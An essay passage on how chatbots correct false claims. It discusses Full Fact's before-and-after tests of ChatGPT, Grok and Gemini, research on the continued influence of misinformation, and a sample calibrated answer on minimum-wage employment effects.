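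Retraining can cause new problems while it fixes old ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that updates may alter both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration. A developer who retrains a model to correct its answer on vaccines would therefore have to measure its calibration again, because the earlier figures would describe a different version of the model.

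### Full Fact's test before and after its corrections

Full Fact (2026) gives the most direct evidence on how quickly popular chatbots drop a false claim. Its journalists asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing their own articles on them. They list 33 errors from before publication, some made by several chatbots, and six from afterwards. Five of the six had also appeared in the earlier round, and one was new.

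Some errors disappeared from one chatbot but not another. Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all said that a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real. Afterwards, only Grok is listed as still saying so. Grok also made the new mistake, denying in the later test that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. It had earlier attributed an invented remark about Britain to him.

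The fall from 33 to six suggests that chatbots can drop a false claim quickly once a reliable correction is available online. But the test had no comparison group of false claims that Full Fact didn't correct, so it can't show how many of the errors would have disappeared anyway as other outlets reported on the claims. Full Fact's corrections were also clear and easy to find, and most of the claims concerned simple questions, such as whether a picture was real. A correction to the minimum-wage literature is more likely to be a technical paper that other economists dispute.

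### Correcting the people who read the answer

When a chatbot stops making a false claim, the people who have already read it don't automatically find out. Psychologists have found that even people who see a correction often keep part of the false belief. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that someone had stored paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if the correction offered another cause.

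*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and suggests that corrections usually remove most, but not quite all, of the influence of false information. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. They worked better when the source of the mistake also corrected it.

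Defenders of neutrality can point out that many users consider their chatbot credible, that it repeats its answer whenever they ask, and that months may pass before anyone discovers a mistake. But because the chatbot made the mistake, it is well placed to correct it. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's earlier claims reduced belief below its starting point. A developer whose system stores past conversations could have it tell affected users, "An earlier answer to your question about this study was wrong, and here is why." The warehouse experiment suggests that such a message should also give the better explanation.

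### Do mistakes from verdicts last longer?

None of this evidence shows that errors from wrong verdicts last longer than errors from balanced answers. Research on corrections follows people who read a specific false statement and then its correction. No study seems to have also followed people who read a balanced account of a settled question, to measure how long they kept believing that experts were divided. The fallibility argument depends on the ratio between these two durations, which is unknown without that comparison.

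Either result is plausible. A wrong verdict gives people a definite claim to remember and repeat, and it may discourage them from looking further. But a definite claim is also easier to catch, and the errors on Full Fact's list are all false statements that someone could check. A summary that gives both sides of the MMR question equal weight contains no false statement, so a fact checker may have nothing to correct, even if readers conclude that doctors are split. The chatbot can go on giving that summary for years, and those readers will never see a correction.

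Neutral answers can also go out of date. A list of possible causes of ulcers would have been outdated by 1996, and a model that had learned the list would be no quicker to drop it than to drop a verdict. If either kind of answer includes a date and names the evidence that would settle the question, a reader can at least see that it needs checking.

### A model answer on the minimum wage

The minimum wage is a hard case for the third view, because the evidence is mixed and readers may drop the hedge. An answer can allow for this by opening with a sentence that would still be defensible if it were all that someone remembered. It can put a rough number beside the verbal phrase, as the research on the IPCC's vocabulary recommends, and attach that number to a claim precise enough to test. The 75 percent in the sample below is a judgement based on the studies described earlier, and nobody can check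 it against an answer key. Another careful reader might say 65 or 85. A chatbot could reply to "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" like this:

> "As of December 2026, there is roughly a 75 percent chance that a moderate rise in the minimum wage causes at least some low-paid workers to lose their jobs, but the loss is probably small compared with the gain in pay. Across 72 published studies, the median estimate is that when a rise lifts a group's average pay by 10 percent, the group loses about 1.3 percent of its jobs. Economists still disagree. The main evidence for larger losses comes from Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, who re-examined two prominent publications in 2026 and generally found significant job losses where the originals had found little or none. Much of the difference depends on whether researchers count jobs directly or as a share of a changing population. This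 answer would shift towards larger losses if other teams counted jobs directly and got the same result in new data, or towards no loss if they found employment holding steady after several more rises. It may not apply to a very large rise. Whether any job losses are worth the higher pay is a question of values, which these studies can't answer."
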